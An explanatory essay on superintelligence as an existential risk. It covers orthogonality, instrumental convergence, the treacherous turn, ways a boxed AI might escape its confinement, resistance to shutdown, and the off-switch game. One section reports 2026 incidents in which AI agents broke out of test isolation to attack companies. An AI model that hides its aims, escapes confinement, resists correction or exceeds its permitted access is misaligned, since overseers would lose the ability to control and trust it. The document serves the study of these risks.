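# Superintelligence as an existential risk: control-focused and outcome-focused approaches

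## What does it mean to frame superintelligence as an existential risk?

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. Since about 2000, a growing number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that building a superintelligence poses such a risk. They frame the danger in two main ways. Those who take a control-focused approach mainly ask whether people can keep control of such a system or align it, that is, give it goals that fit what people want. Those who take an outcome-focused approach mainly ask what kind of world results and for whom, and they treat control as one of several means to a good outcome.

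The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work recurs throughout the debate, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Burden and colleagues (2023) point out in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, that he deliberately left open how anyone would build one. A program that outplays every human at Go does not meet the definition, and neither does a system that only matches people in every field. It is less certain whether being smarter in every field has a single, well-defined meaning. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which any two agents could be ranked, and that neither discusses the concept at any length in his books.

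### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. Under this scheme, a Nazi-style Reich that never ended would be an existential catastrophe, but one that lasted ten years would be horrible yet endurable for the species, because humanity could eventually recover.

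Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tightened the wording. Extinction now had to be "premature" to count, and where intelligent life survived, what it stood to lose for good was most of its potential for "desirable" development. He also listed four classes of existential risk:

- human extinction, before humanity has developed most of the technology it could;
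- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets that far;
- flawed realization, in which it does get there, but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

Extinction and stagnation can be described without a value judgment, but identifying flawed realization or ruination requires some standard of what a good future would be. Bostrom accepts that existential risk is therefore partly an evaluative notion.

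In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that, in speaking of humanity, he does not mean to leave out the environment, other animals or the successors of our species. Ord says humanity can lose its potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. He classifies such dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them.

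These definitions all describe how things end up. None of them mentions machines, or says who must have been in charge. A permanent tyranny therefore qualifies even if nobody dies of it, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, has worked out how one might make that exact. Her approach uses extinction as a yardstick. Let E be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value on the supposition that some event C happens, and E(X) its expected value on the supposition that humanity at once and painlessly dies out. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

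E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. Suppose the future is worth 100 units now and extinction would leave 0. With α at 90%, a world dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe if it leaves fewer than 10 units; with α at 50%, it counts if it leaves fewer than 50. The choice of α is admittedly arbitrary, and it decides whether a future that is merely half ruined belongs in the category at all.

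One of Greaves's test cases for her definitions involves AI directly. A totalitarian government takes over the world, and a resistance forms. People keep hoping to overthrow the government within their lifetimes, but powerful AI has made its rule permanent, and only the regime's inner core knows this. Greaves is inclined to think the catastrophe happens at the takeover, whether or not anyone ever finds out. Measuring catastrophes against premature extinction works only for people who think extinction would be enormously bad, which some theories of value deny. She expects that even people who deny this would want a word for outcomes like the permanent regime.

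Taken literally, outcome-based definitions of existential catastrophe also leave open whether human extinction counts, because that depends on what comes next. Greaves argues that AI systems replacing *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. Bostrom likewise defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. His example of a failed succession is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody is there to enjoy it. The plainer definition at the start of this section counts human extinction in any case.

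Many writers use the term more loosely. The review *Extinction of the human species* quotes Bostrom's 2013 definition and notes that it includes collapse and dystopia, but then treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes. Müller cites the same 2013 paper for a narrow reading that covers only extinction, though extinction is just one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. Much of the argument about superintelligence concerns futures in which many people are still alive, so readers who equate existential risk with extinction will miss that part of it.

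Bostrom also defines "risk" relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later work showed that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because those who ran it could not be sure. By that standard, superintelligence could be an existential risk today even if it later turns out to be harmless. Müller is sceptical of much of this literature but accepts a similar point, that even someone who thinks the scenario improbable may be wrong, and that the stakes justify discussing it.

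### Control and alignment

Writers on superintelligence most often propose loss of control as the cause of an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, a capable system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, and they cannot stop it. Control here means people's continuing ability to direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop AI systems and cannot regain the ability.

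Alignment is harder to define. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A machine that carried out the wishes of a dictator would meet that definition. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on whose values are meant, and the disagreement over what alignment is begins with that choice.

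Müller separates two problems that are both often called "the control problem". The narrow problem is how humans can remain in control of an AI system once it is superintelligent. The wide problem, which some writers call value alignment, is how to make sure that the system turns out to be positive as humans perceive it. People could solve the narrow problem and still fail at the wide one. Müller gives the example of King Midas, who got exactly the power he asked for and understood its consequences too late.

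Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for, and everyone agrees on the wish. Control is perfect, because the genie will do as it is told. In Bostrom's view, humanity still faces an existential risk, because it may pick a future that looks like the best available when it chooses but is in fact dismally flawed. This is a problem even for the wide control problem as Müller words it. If success means a result that people perceive as positive, then whether an outcome counts as success depends heavily on when people are asked and how well they understand what they are getting.

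### Four combinations of control and outcome

Control and outcome can vary separately, which gives four combinations. The table puts one case in each.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep control** | A docile machine does humanity's inventing and tells people how to keep it in check | A small group directs the first superintelligence and uses it to found a lasting world tyranny |
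| **People do not keep control** | A "Friendly" AI holds overwhelming power and carries out humanity's well-informed wishes | A machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory |

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Bostrom's 2002 paper raised the risk of tyranny: if a few people controlled the first superintelligence and could choose its goals, the resulting world might reflect only the idiosyncratic values of its owners or designers.

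The paperclip factory example also comes from Bostrom, and Burden and colleagues set out its steps. A system given the trivial goal of making paperclips works out that it could make more of them from the planet and its inhabitants. It has reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Capping the order at a million does not help, because the system can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly. It therefore has reason to keep counting, using ever more of the planet's matter to do so.

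The idea of Friendly AI comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prolific writer on the subject. He expected the first AI able to improve itself beyond the human level to have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and asked what would make it use that power well. In 2004 he proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the idea that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, wherever those wishes agree. He did not settle how much agreement this requires. Burden and colleagues say that Yudkowsky at this stage thought superintelligences could be controlled if their makers could make them Friendly. That is control in Müller's wide sense, but nobody could necessarily correct a benevolent system with absolute power or switch it off. In that sense it is out of control, so the case belongs in the lower row.

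Control-focused writers concentrate on the paperclip factory, where humans lose control of the AI and the outcome is bad, and their remedy is to keep humans in control. They also worry about a Friendly AI that humans don't control, because nobody could correct it if its makers had got the values slightly wrong. Outcome-focused writers worry about bad outcomes whether or not humans are in control, so a tyranny whose rulers control the AI concerns them as much as the paperclip factory does. They also ask who decides that an outcome is good, and whether the people who bore the risk agreed to it.

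The word "people" is a weak point in the grid because it doesn't specify which people. The tyranny sits in the upper row because some people can still direct the machine. Nearly everyone else has lost all say, and for them a machine that obeys a dictator may differ little from one that obeys nobody. Defining control as control by humanity at large would move the tyranny down a row, and much of the disagreement between the framings would then be about that definition. Bostrom describes a human mind that is copied onto a computer, enhanced until it outstrips everyone, and then takes over the world. This case fits neither row well because it is unclear whether a person is in control.

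"Control-focused" and "outcome-focused" are analytic labels. Few authors would apply them to their own work, and many combine the two approaches, sometimes on the same page. For example, Bostrom's 2002 list of ways to lose the future includes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over, followed directly by a tyranny.

The labels also cut across the better-known division between AI safety research and AI ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. According to the paper, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. This resembles the contrast between control and outcome, and both raise the question of whose values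 a system serves. But the ethics researchers in the study work mainly on present harms such as biased decisions, while an outcome-focused writer on superintelligence may care almost only about the very long run.

### A short history

Both concerns are older than the field. Turing (1951) said in a Manchester lecture, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) worried that machines could cause harm by doing what they are told. In his example, a machine that plays a war game by badly chosen rules wins on points but sacrifices everything its country cares about, including national survival. Good (1965) then described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines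 design ever better machines.

Organised work began in 2000, when Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute first aimed to build a safe advanced AI, but later turned to the dangers of building one, and in 2012 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gathered the arguments of the previous decade and brought them to a wide public, with praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. By 2026 governments were also using the word "superintelligence".

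## Why might humans lose control of a superintelligence?

Academics, AI companies and governments now all discuss the risk of losing control of AI, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI loss of control* (2026). The argument behind that worry is older. Bostrom set out much of it in a short paper in 2012 and the whole of it in his book *Superintelligence* two years later. It runs roughly as follows:

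1. People may build a machine far more intelligent than themselves, and nothing guarantees that it will be docile.
2. A highly intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, including goals that are worthless or harmful to people.
3. Whatever its final goal, it would probably have reason to gather resources and resist interference.
4. While it was weak it would have reason to behave well, so its good behaviour would prove little.
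5. Once it was strong, people could not undo the first serious failure.

Humans could lose control of a superintelligence even if it didn't hate anyone. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), the philosopher Nicholas Agar, a critic of the argument, compares the imagined machine to a person who has nothing against ants but sprays the ones on a kitchen bench because they are in the way.

### The argument step by step

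The argument starts from Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. But people could trust the machine's advice only if it were already disposed to help them, and that disposition is what they would be trying to secure.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent can use that skill for any purpose, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the decimals of pi for ever. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold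 a complicated goal, and a system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence would not necessarily understand ethics better than people do, or act on what it understood. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would support this, but Bostrom does not want his thesis to depend on Hume. Even if moral beliefs can motivate, an agent might have another desire strong enough to override them. It might also be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be very intelligent in the sense that matters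 for predicting what he will do.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. It doesn't settle how likely a bad goal is or how hard it would be to give a machine a good one, though Bostrom suspects that a machine that cares only about pi would be easier to build than one that values human welfare. *Arguing orthogonality, published form*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends a narrower thesis that is closer to engineering. It first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. It then argues that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with a very broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. These claims would still not establish which goals a particular method of building AI tends to produce.

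A machine that only wants to calculate pi sounds harmless. Bostrom's reason for thinking otherwise is instrumental convergence. Some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent that still exists tomorrow can work towards its goal tomorrow, even if it places no value on survival as such.
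- **Goal-content integrity.** If someone changes the agent's final goal, its future self will stop working for the present one, so it has reason to prevent the change.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning usually makes for better decisions.
- **Technological perfection.** More efficient tools turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

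Bostrom argues that even an agent with modest aims might keep acquiring resources after it seemed to have enough. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet, for example, could use material from elsewhere to build computers that plan the planet's affairs better, or to build further defences around it. If self-copying space probes let it expand with very little effort, even a tiny benefit would justify expanding. On this account, humans could be in danger both because they might interfere and because they are made of usable matter.

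Bostrom qualifies the argument in ways that popular versions tend to omit. An agent sometimes has reason to change its own goals, such as to convince a trading partner that it will keep a bargain. An agent with rivals of similar power may find no resources left to seize, or none worth the effort. He says the strategic considerations here are not yet well understood. Knowing an agent's instrumental aims is also not enough to predict its actions, because a superintelligence could find ways to pursue them that no human has thought of. The paper's scenarios of unlimited expansion mostly concern an agent with no serious rivals, and the argument is much weaker without that assumption.

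Instrumental convergence also makes cooperation hard to interpret. Bostrom's 2012 paper ends with an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi and promotes human welfare because doing so happens to serve that goal. If it comes to expect that it could calculate more decimals in a world without humans, its behaviour changes at once. In *Superintelligence*, he called this kind of reversal the treacherous turn. An AI with unfriendly goals cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or alter it, and turns on them when it is strong enough to win.

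Ordinary testing would not expose an AI that waits to seize control until its chance of success is high enough. Suppose the AI gets 100 units of what it values if it keeps cooperating, 1,000 if it seizes control, and nothing if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt has an expected value of 1,000 × *p*, which exceeds the value of cooperating only when *p* is above 10%. Below that point, the AI behaves exactly as a loyal system would, so testers could watch both for years without being able to tell them apart. The numbers are arbitrary, and the calculation assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An AI that overestimated them could try too early, fail and reveal its aims.

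The last step in the argument is that people could not recover from a successful turn. A superintelligence with a reason to preserve itself would resist shutdown, and one with a reason to preserve its goals would resist reprogramming. As software, it could also copy itself. Bostrom therefore thinks people have a limited time to shape the goals of the machines that will lead to superintelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy likewise says in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker systems but only one at controlling a superintelligence that improves itself. Engineers normally make aircraft and bridges safe by studying the ones that fail, but they could not do this with a superintelligence if people were unable to recover from its first serious failure.

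### Limiting what a system can do or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the possible remedies into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which gives it goals that would not lead it to cause harm even if it could. Capability control includes confining the system, building it with limited abilities, and installing tripwires that shut it down if it shows signs of dangerous behaviour.

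Bostrom regards capability control as a temporary aid at best. One form is confinement, or "boxing", in which people cut an AI off from the internet and from any machinery it could use to act in the world. He suggests that the AI might still generate radio signals with its own circuits or persuade a human gatekeeper to let it out. People could guard against both, but they would also have to anticipate every other escape route, and the AI looking for those routes would be more intelligent than they are. Confinement also conflicts with the purpose of building the AI, which must communicate with people to be useful but could use any answer to influence them.

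Bostrom puts more trust in motivation selection, because a system with the right goals would have no reason to try to escape human control. But he does not think it is easy, because people have to state or teach the goal, and a powerful system may satisfy it in a way they never intended. His examples are an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces into constant grins, and one that makes them happy by placing electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Agar compares this to human evolution. Natural selection made sex pleasurable, which led people to reproduce, but people invented contraception and kept the pleasure. If evolution had been trying to control us, it would have failed because it gave us a desire that usually, but not always, led to reproduction.

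Bostrom's reasoning about goal-content integrity implies that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would resist having it replaced. Its makers would therefore need to get the goal right early or build a machine that accepts correction, which is the aim of designs meant to make machines defer to people. Capability control could still be valuable if it gave people more time to work on goals.

### Three stronger claims

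Bostrom argues that loss of control is a serious danger and a plausible result of building superintelligence without solving these problems. Other writers make stronger claims, for different reasons.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) likewise gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current understanding or techniques. The institute reasons that AI will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to ban the development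 of superintelligence.

The institute argues that AI will not stop at the human level, citing the board game Go as an example. Within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero taught itself to outplay every human in three days, without seeing a human game. The institute adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can enlarge an AI by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would halt for long at human ability, but weaker evidence about how quickly an AI would master politics or war. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can easily play itself millions of times.

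The pessimism depends mostly on the claim that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals, and orthogonality alone cannot support that claim. Believing that bad goals are very likely also requires believing that present training methods seldom produce the goals developers want, or that developers cannot tell when they have succeeded. Yudkowsky does not think giving a superintelligence the right goals is impossible. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that with 200 years and no penalty for failure he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of solving the problem eventually. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore depends heavily on how much time and how many attempts people will get.

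Yampolskiy claims that nobody can solve the control problem. He criticizes researchers for assuming it is solvable without proving it, and he argues that every form of control requires people to give up something they need. He illustrates this with a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | It stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway |
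| Implicit | It stops at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | It guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop |
| Delegated | It never waits for an order, and stops at a gym because the passenger could use the exercise |

Yampolskiy concludes that people cannot have both control and safety, whether they keep control or hand it to a machine. Under explicit control, the machine carries out people's orders, even mistaken or malicious ones. Under delegated control, people no longer decide anything, but the machine may look after them well, so Yampolskiy accepts that losing control need not be an existential catastrophe.

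His argument doesn't fully support his conclusion. The abstract says that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI, which many optimists would grant. He then concludes that the problem is unsolvable, on the grounds that partial safety does not exist where extinction is at stake. That is hard to accept, because a method that cut the chance of extinction from 50% to 1% would be enormously valuable even though it guaranteed nothing. One of the proofs he reproduces, from another writer, has a similar limitation. It shows that someone could take a safe AI program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result with no way to recall it. This is a good reason to think that one safe design would not make the whole world safe, but it doesn't show that no one could build a controllable system.

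Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, makes a case in *Control Inversion* (2025) that depends less on the machine having bad goals. He says that to have meaningful control of a system, people must be able to understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that they would lose these abilities for three reasons. A system that resisted control would be a faster and better strategist than its overseers. A system that did not resist would still think too quickly, and in too complex a way, for people to supervise it meaningfully. And competing companies and countries have reason to delegate more and more to their machines, whatever the risk.

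Aguirre illustrates the problem of speed with a chief executive whose staff work fifty times faster than she does. During one of her days, they do seven weeks of work. By the time she has read a report and replied, the situation it described is long past. She can lose control even if her employees are loyal, because they keep working while she reads. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* (issue 435, 2025) that the paper "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

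According to Aguirre, the winner of a race to superintelligence would therefore gain little from it, because such a system would absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. Unlike Yampolskiy, he thinks developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by mathematically verifying their systems and expanding their abilities gradually, but they would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities. The chief executive's story also shows that his argument does not fully establish that catastrophe would follow. If her staff are loyal and competent, the company may prosper even though she is in charge only on paper. Someone who accepts the point about speed still needs a reason to think the machines would use their power badly, or needs to believe that people's loss of power is itself the disaster.

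### Does the argument rely on two meanings of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need more of the general intelligence that humans have. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given goal. If the two premises use the word in different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

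Müller and Cannon ask whether "intelligence" can have the same meaning in both premises. They first try general intelligence. Humans can question whether their goals are worth pursuing and sometimes change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life, and it is unclear why a machine with greater general intelligence could not do the same. They then try instrumental intelligence. A chess program plays far better than any human but is not dangerous, because it takes account of nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take account of facts outside the game, such as that it cannot win if someone turns it off.

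Proponents of the argument imagine a superintelligent Go program that can think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary, because once the program can think the first thought, they see no principled place for its reflections to stop.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all the intelligence involved can be instrumental, including the ability to reflect on goals. For example, a paperclip-making AI might consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has at that moment for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing goals nearly always loses by that standard, so the AI can reflect on its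 goal and still keep it.

Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first one adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promises to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI will rewrite its goal because doing so will preserve more paperclips. He says the Go program can consider the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility", but will reject it as false because, to this program, "negative utility" means fewer games won. Greater intelligence would not help, because it makes an agent less likely to accept claims it has reason to think false.

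This reply assumes, as Häggström admits, that there is no moral standard that binds the machine whatever its goals are. His defence would largely fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and any agent that discovered them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Even if it did, people might not be safe, because if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

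Häggström has the stronger argument. The case for risk requires only that people might build a superintelligence that keeps a bad goal, not that every possible superintelligence would keep one. Human experience suggests that reflection does not reliably correct bad goals, since people who think hard about their goals do not all arrive at good ones. Müller and Cannon are still right that the conclusion depends heavily on what kind of mind one imagines. Häggström imagines a machine that tests every proposal against a single, clear final goal. He grants that humans are not like this, and his earlier paper *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) treats the messiness of human motivation as one of four challenges to the theory he defends. An AI with many partly inconsistent aims might revise them often, for better or worse.

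Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. Machines that reflect on their goals might drift towards one of a limited number of stable end points, and developers would then need to start them off close to a good one. Müller and Cannon still say that a highly capable but purely instrumental system could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

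### Would people get a second chance?

Agar accepts that nobody can yet control a superintelligence, but he argues that people can reasonably expect to learn how. He compares the problem to building a car battery with a range of 600 kilometres, which nobody could do in 2016, although engineers knew what sort of work would lead to one. He contrasts this with bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus, for which no existing line of research pointed to a solution. Agar thinks the solution to controlling AI will come from progress in AI itself, so delaying that progress would delay the solution.

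Agar also accuses Bostrom of conflating two claims. Bostrom shows that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed the goal of exterminating humanity, but it does not follow that progress in AI is likely to produce a superintelligence with that goal. The thought experiments about escaping from boxes support only the first claim, and Agar thinks there will probably never be a superintelligence with that goal.

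His reason is that machines will learn to act in the world gradually. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could not have planned a trip to any of the cities it named. Agar calls such systems clumsy agents because they may know a great deal but are poor at making and carrying out plans. If a clumsy system forms a harmful goal, people will probably notice. He imagines a cancer-research computer that decides to give people cancer and starts recommending tobacco and sunbeds. Its engineers would correct it as parents correct a child, and could also rewrite its code. By the time machines became skilled agents, people would have had many "do overs". Agar also expects a variety of AIs to keep each other in check, much as communities restrain their more dangerous members.

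Even if the first serious failure were irreversible, Agar could still argue that people would have many chances to correct mistakes before it. But early mistakes would teach people what they need to know only if the mistakes were visible and the fixes kept working in much more capable systems. The treacherous turn is a reason to doubt both conditions. A system that understood its situation would hide its aims while people could still correct it, so engineers would fix the faults they saw and might take the lack of further faults as proof of success.

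Agar's best answer is that concealment is a difficult skill. To deceive its developers for years, a system would need a detailed grasp of what they know and how they would react, which a clumsy agent lacks. In the calculation above, a system that misjudged its chances would strike at 2% and fail, and people would learn from it. This answer works if people become good at detecting deception at least as early as machines become good at it, which nobody can guarantee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects early AI to have a mix of subhuman and superhuman skills, in which case a system could be an excellent deceiver while it was still clumsy at other things. Aguirre says that increasingly capable systems already show strategic deception and resistance to shutdown. That partly supports Agar, because researchers found these problems in systems they could still correct, but it also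 suggests that systems can become deceptive before they are superintelligent.

Agar expected programmers to correct a misbehaving AI by finding and rewriting the offending lines of code. That is usually impossible in today's leading systems, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Developers can retrain such a system, but they then have to judge from its behaviour whether its aims have changed or only how it acts when observed. Agar's case for gradual learning still holds, though people would have less insight into the machine than he assumed. The case is strongest if progress is slow enough for people to study each generation of systems before building the next, which is in tension with his advice against delay.

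### AI agents outside their limits in 2026

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test in which they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

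These incidents support part of the control-focused argument. METR judged that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked. Nobody had asked them to attack another company. They appear to have attacked it as a means to something else, as instrumental convergence would predict, although habits picked up in training might produce the same behaviour without any long chain of reasoning about goals. The Hugging Face incident also counts against Agar's hope that AIs will restrain one another, since more than half of the agents took part. However, they all came from one developer, and Agar had a more varied community in mind.

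It also took people time to work out what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers four days later, on 20 July. Four days is short for most investigations, but it would be a long time if a system were fast enough to resemble the staff in Aguirre's story.

None of this was loss of control in the full sense, which would mean that people could not regain the ability to direct or stop the system. OpenAI moved to contain its agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. No superintelligence was involved, and in Anthropic's case the people who set up the tests were partly at fault. Agar could fairly call both cases do-overs. But they cannot show whether a more capable system would hide its aims until nobody could stop it, because people caught these failures and the treacherous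 turn is about failures that they would not catch in time.

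## Could a superintelligence be built to defer to people?

Bostrom's argument implies that a machine with a fixed goal would try to stop people from switching it off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known proposal for avoiding this. He thinks it is a mistake to give machines fixed goals at all.

### Russell's diagnosis and remedy

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that AI research has worked with the wrong definition of success. Researchers specify an objective and build a machine that achieves it as well as possible. But nobody can write down everything people care about, and a capable machine may sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out. Russell imagines a robot that makes the oceans less acidic, as its makers asked, by a method that asphyxiates humanity. Such a machine would also have the reason to preserve itself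 that Bostrom described. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

His remedy consists of three principles for developers:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about them.

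Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything a person might care about, however far in the future. His case for safety depends mostly on the second principle, because a machine that knows it may be wrong about what people want has a reason to watch them, ask them questions and let them stop it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Russell is one of the paper's authors. In the model, a robot is considering an action, and a person can switch the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what U is. It has three options:

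- It can act at once and bypass the person. This is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the action and leaving the person free to use the switch.

If the robot defers, a rational person who knows U will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative. The person therefore gets the larger of U and 0, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

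For example, suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +4 and a 40% chance of being worth −5.

| What the robot does | Result if the action is good (60%) | Result if the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defers | +4 | 0 | 2.4 |

The robot's expected value is 2 higher if it defers than if it acts at once, because the person would prevent a 40% chance of losing 5 (0.4 × 5 = 2).

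This result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as evidence. If the switch instead went off at random half the time, leaving it connected would be worth only half of 0.4, and the robot would do better to disable it. A person, by contrast, tends to press the switch when the action is bad. The robot defers because it wants what is good for the person and expects the person to know more about that than it does, not because a separate rule tells it to obey.

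### What if people make mistakes?

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Suppose the person in the example makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 5 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*.

Acting at once is still worth 0.4, so the robot stops deferring when *e* exceeds about 45%. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so this robot will defer even to someone whose judgement is only a little better than chance. It does so only because it is very unsure about the action itself.

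Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. They imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has reliable information about what it should do, and the toddler cannot judge whether it is driving well, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. This is a problem for Russell's approach because adults may be no better able to judge a superintelligence's actions than the toddler is to judge the car's driving.

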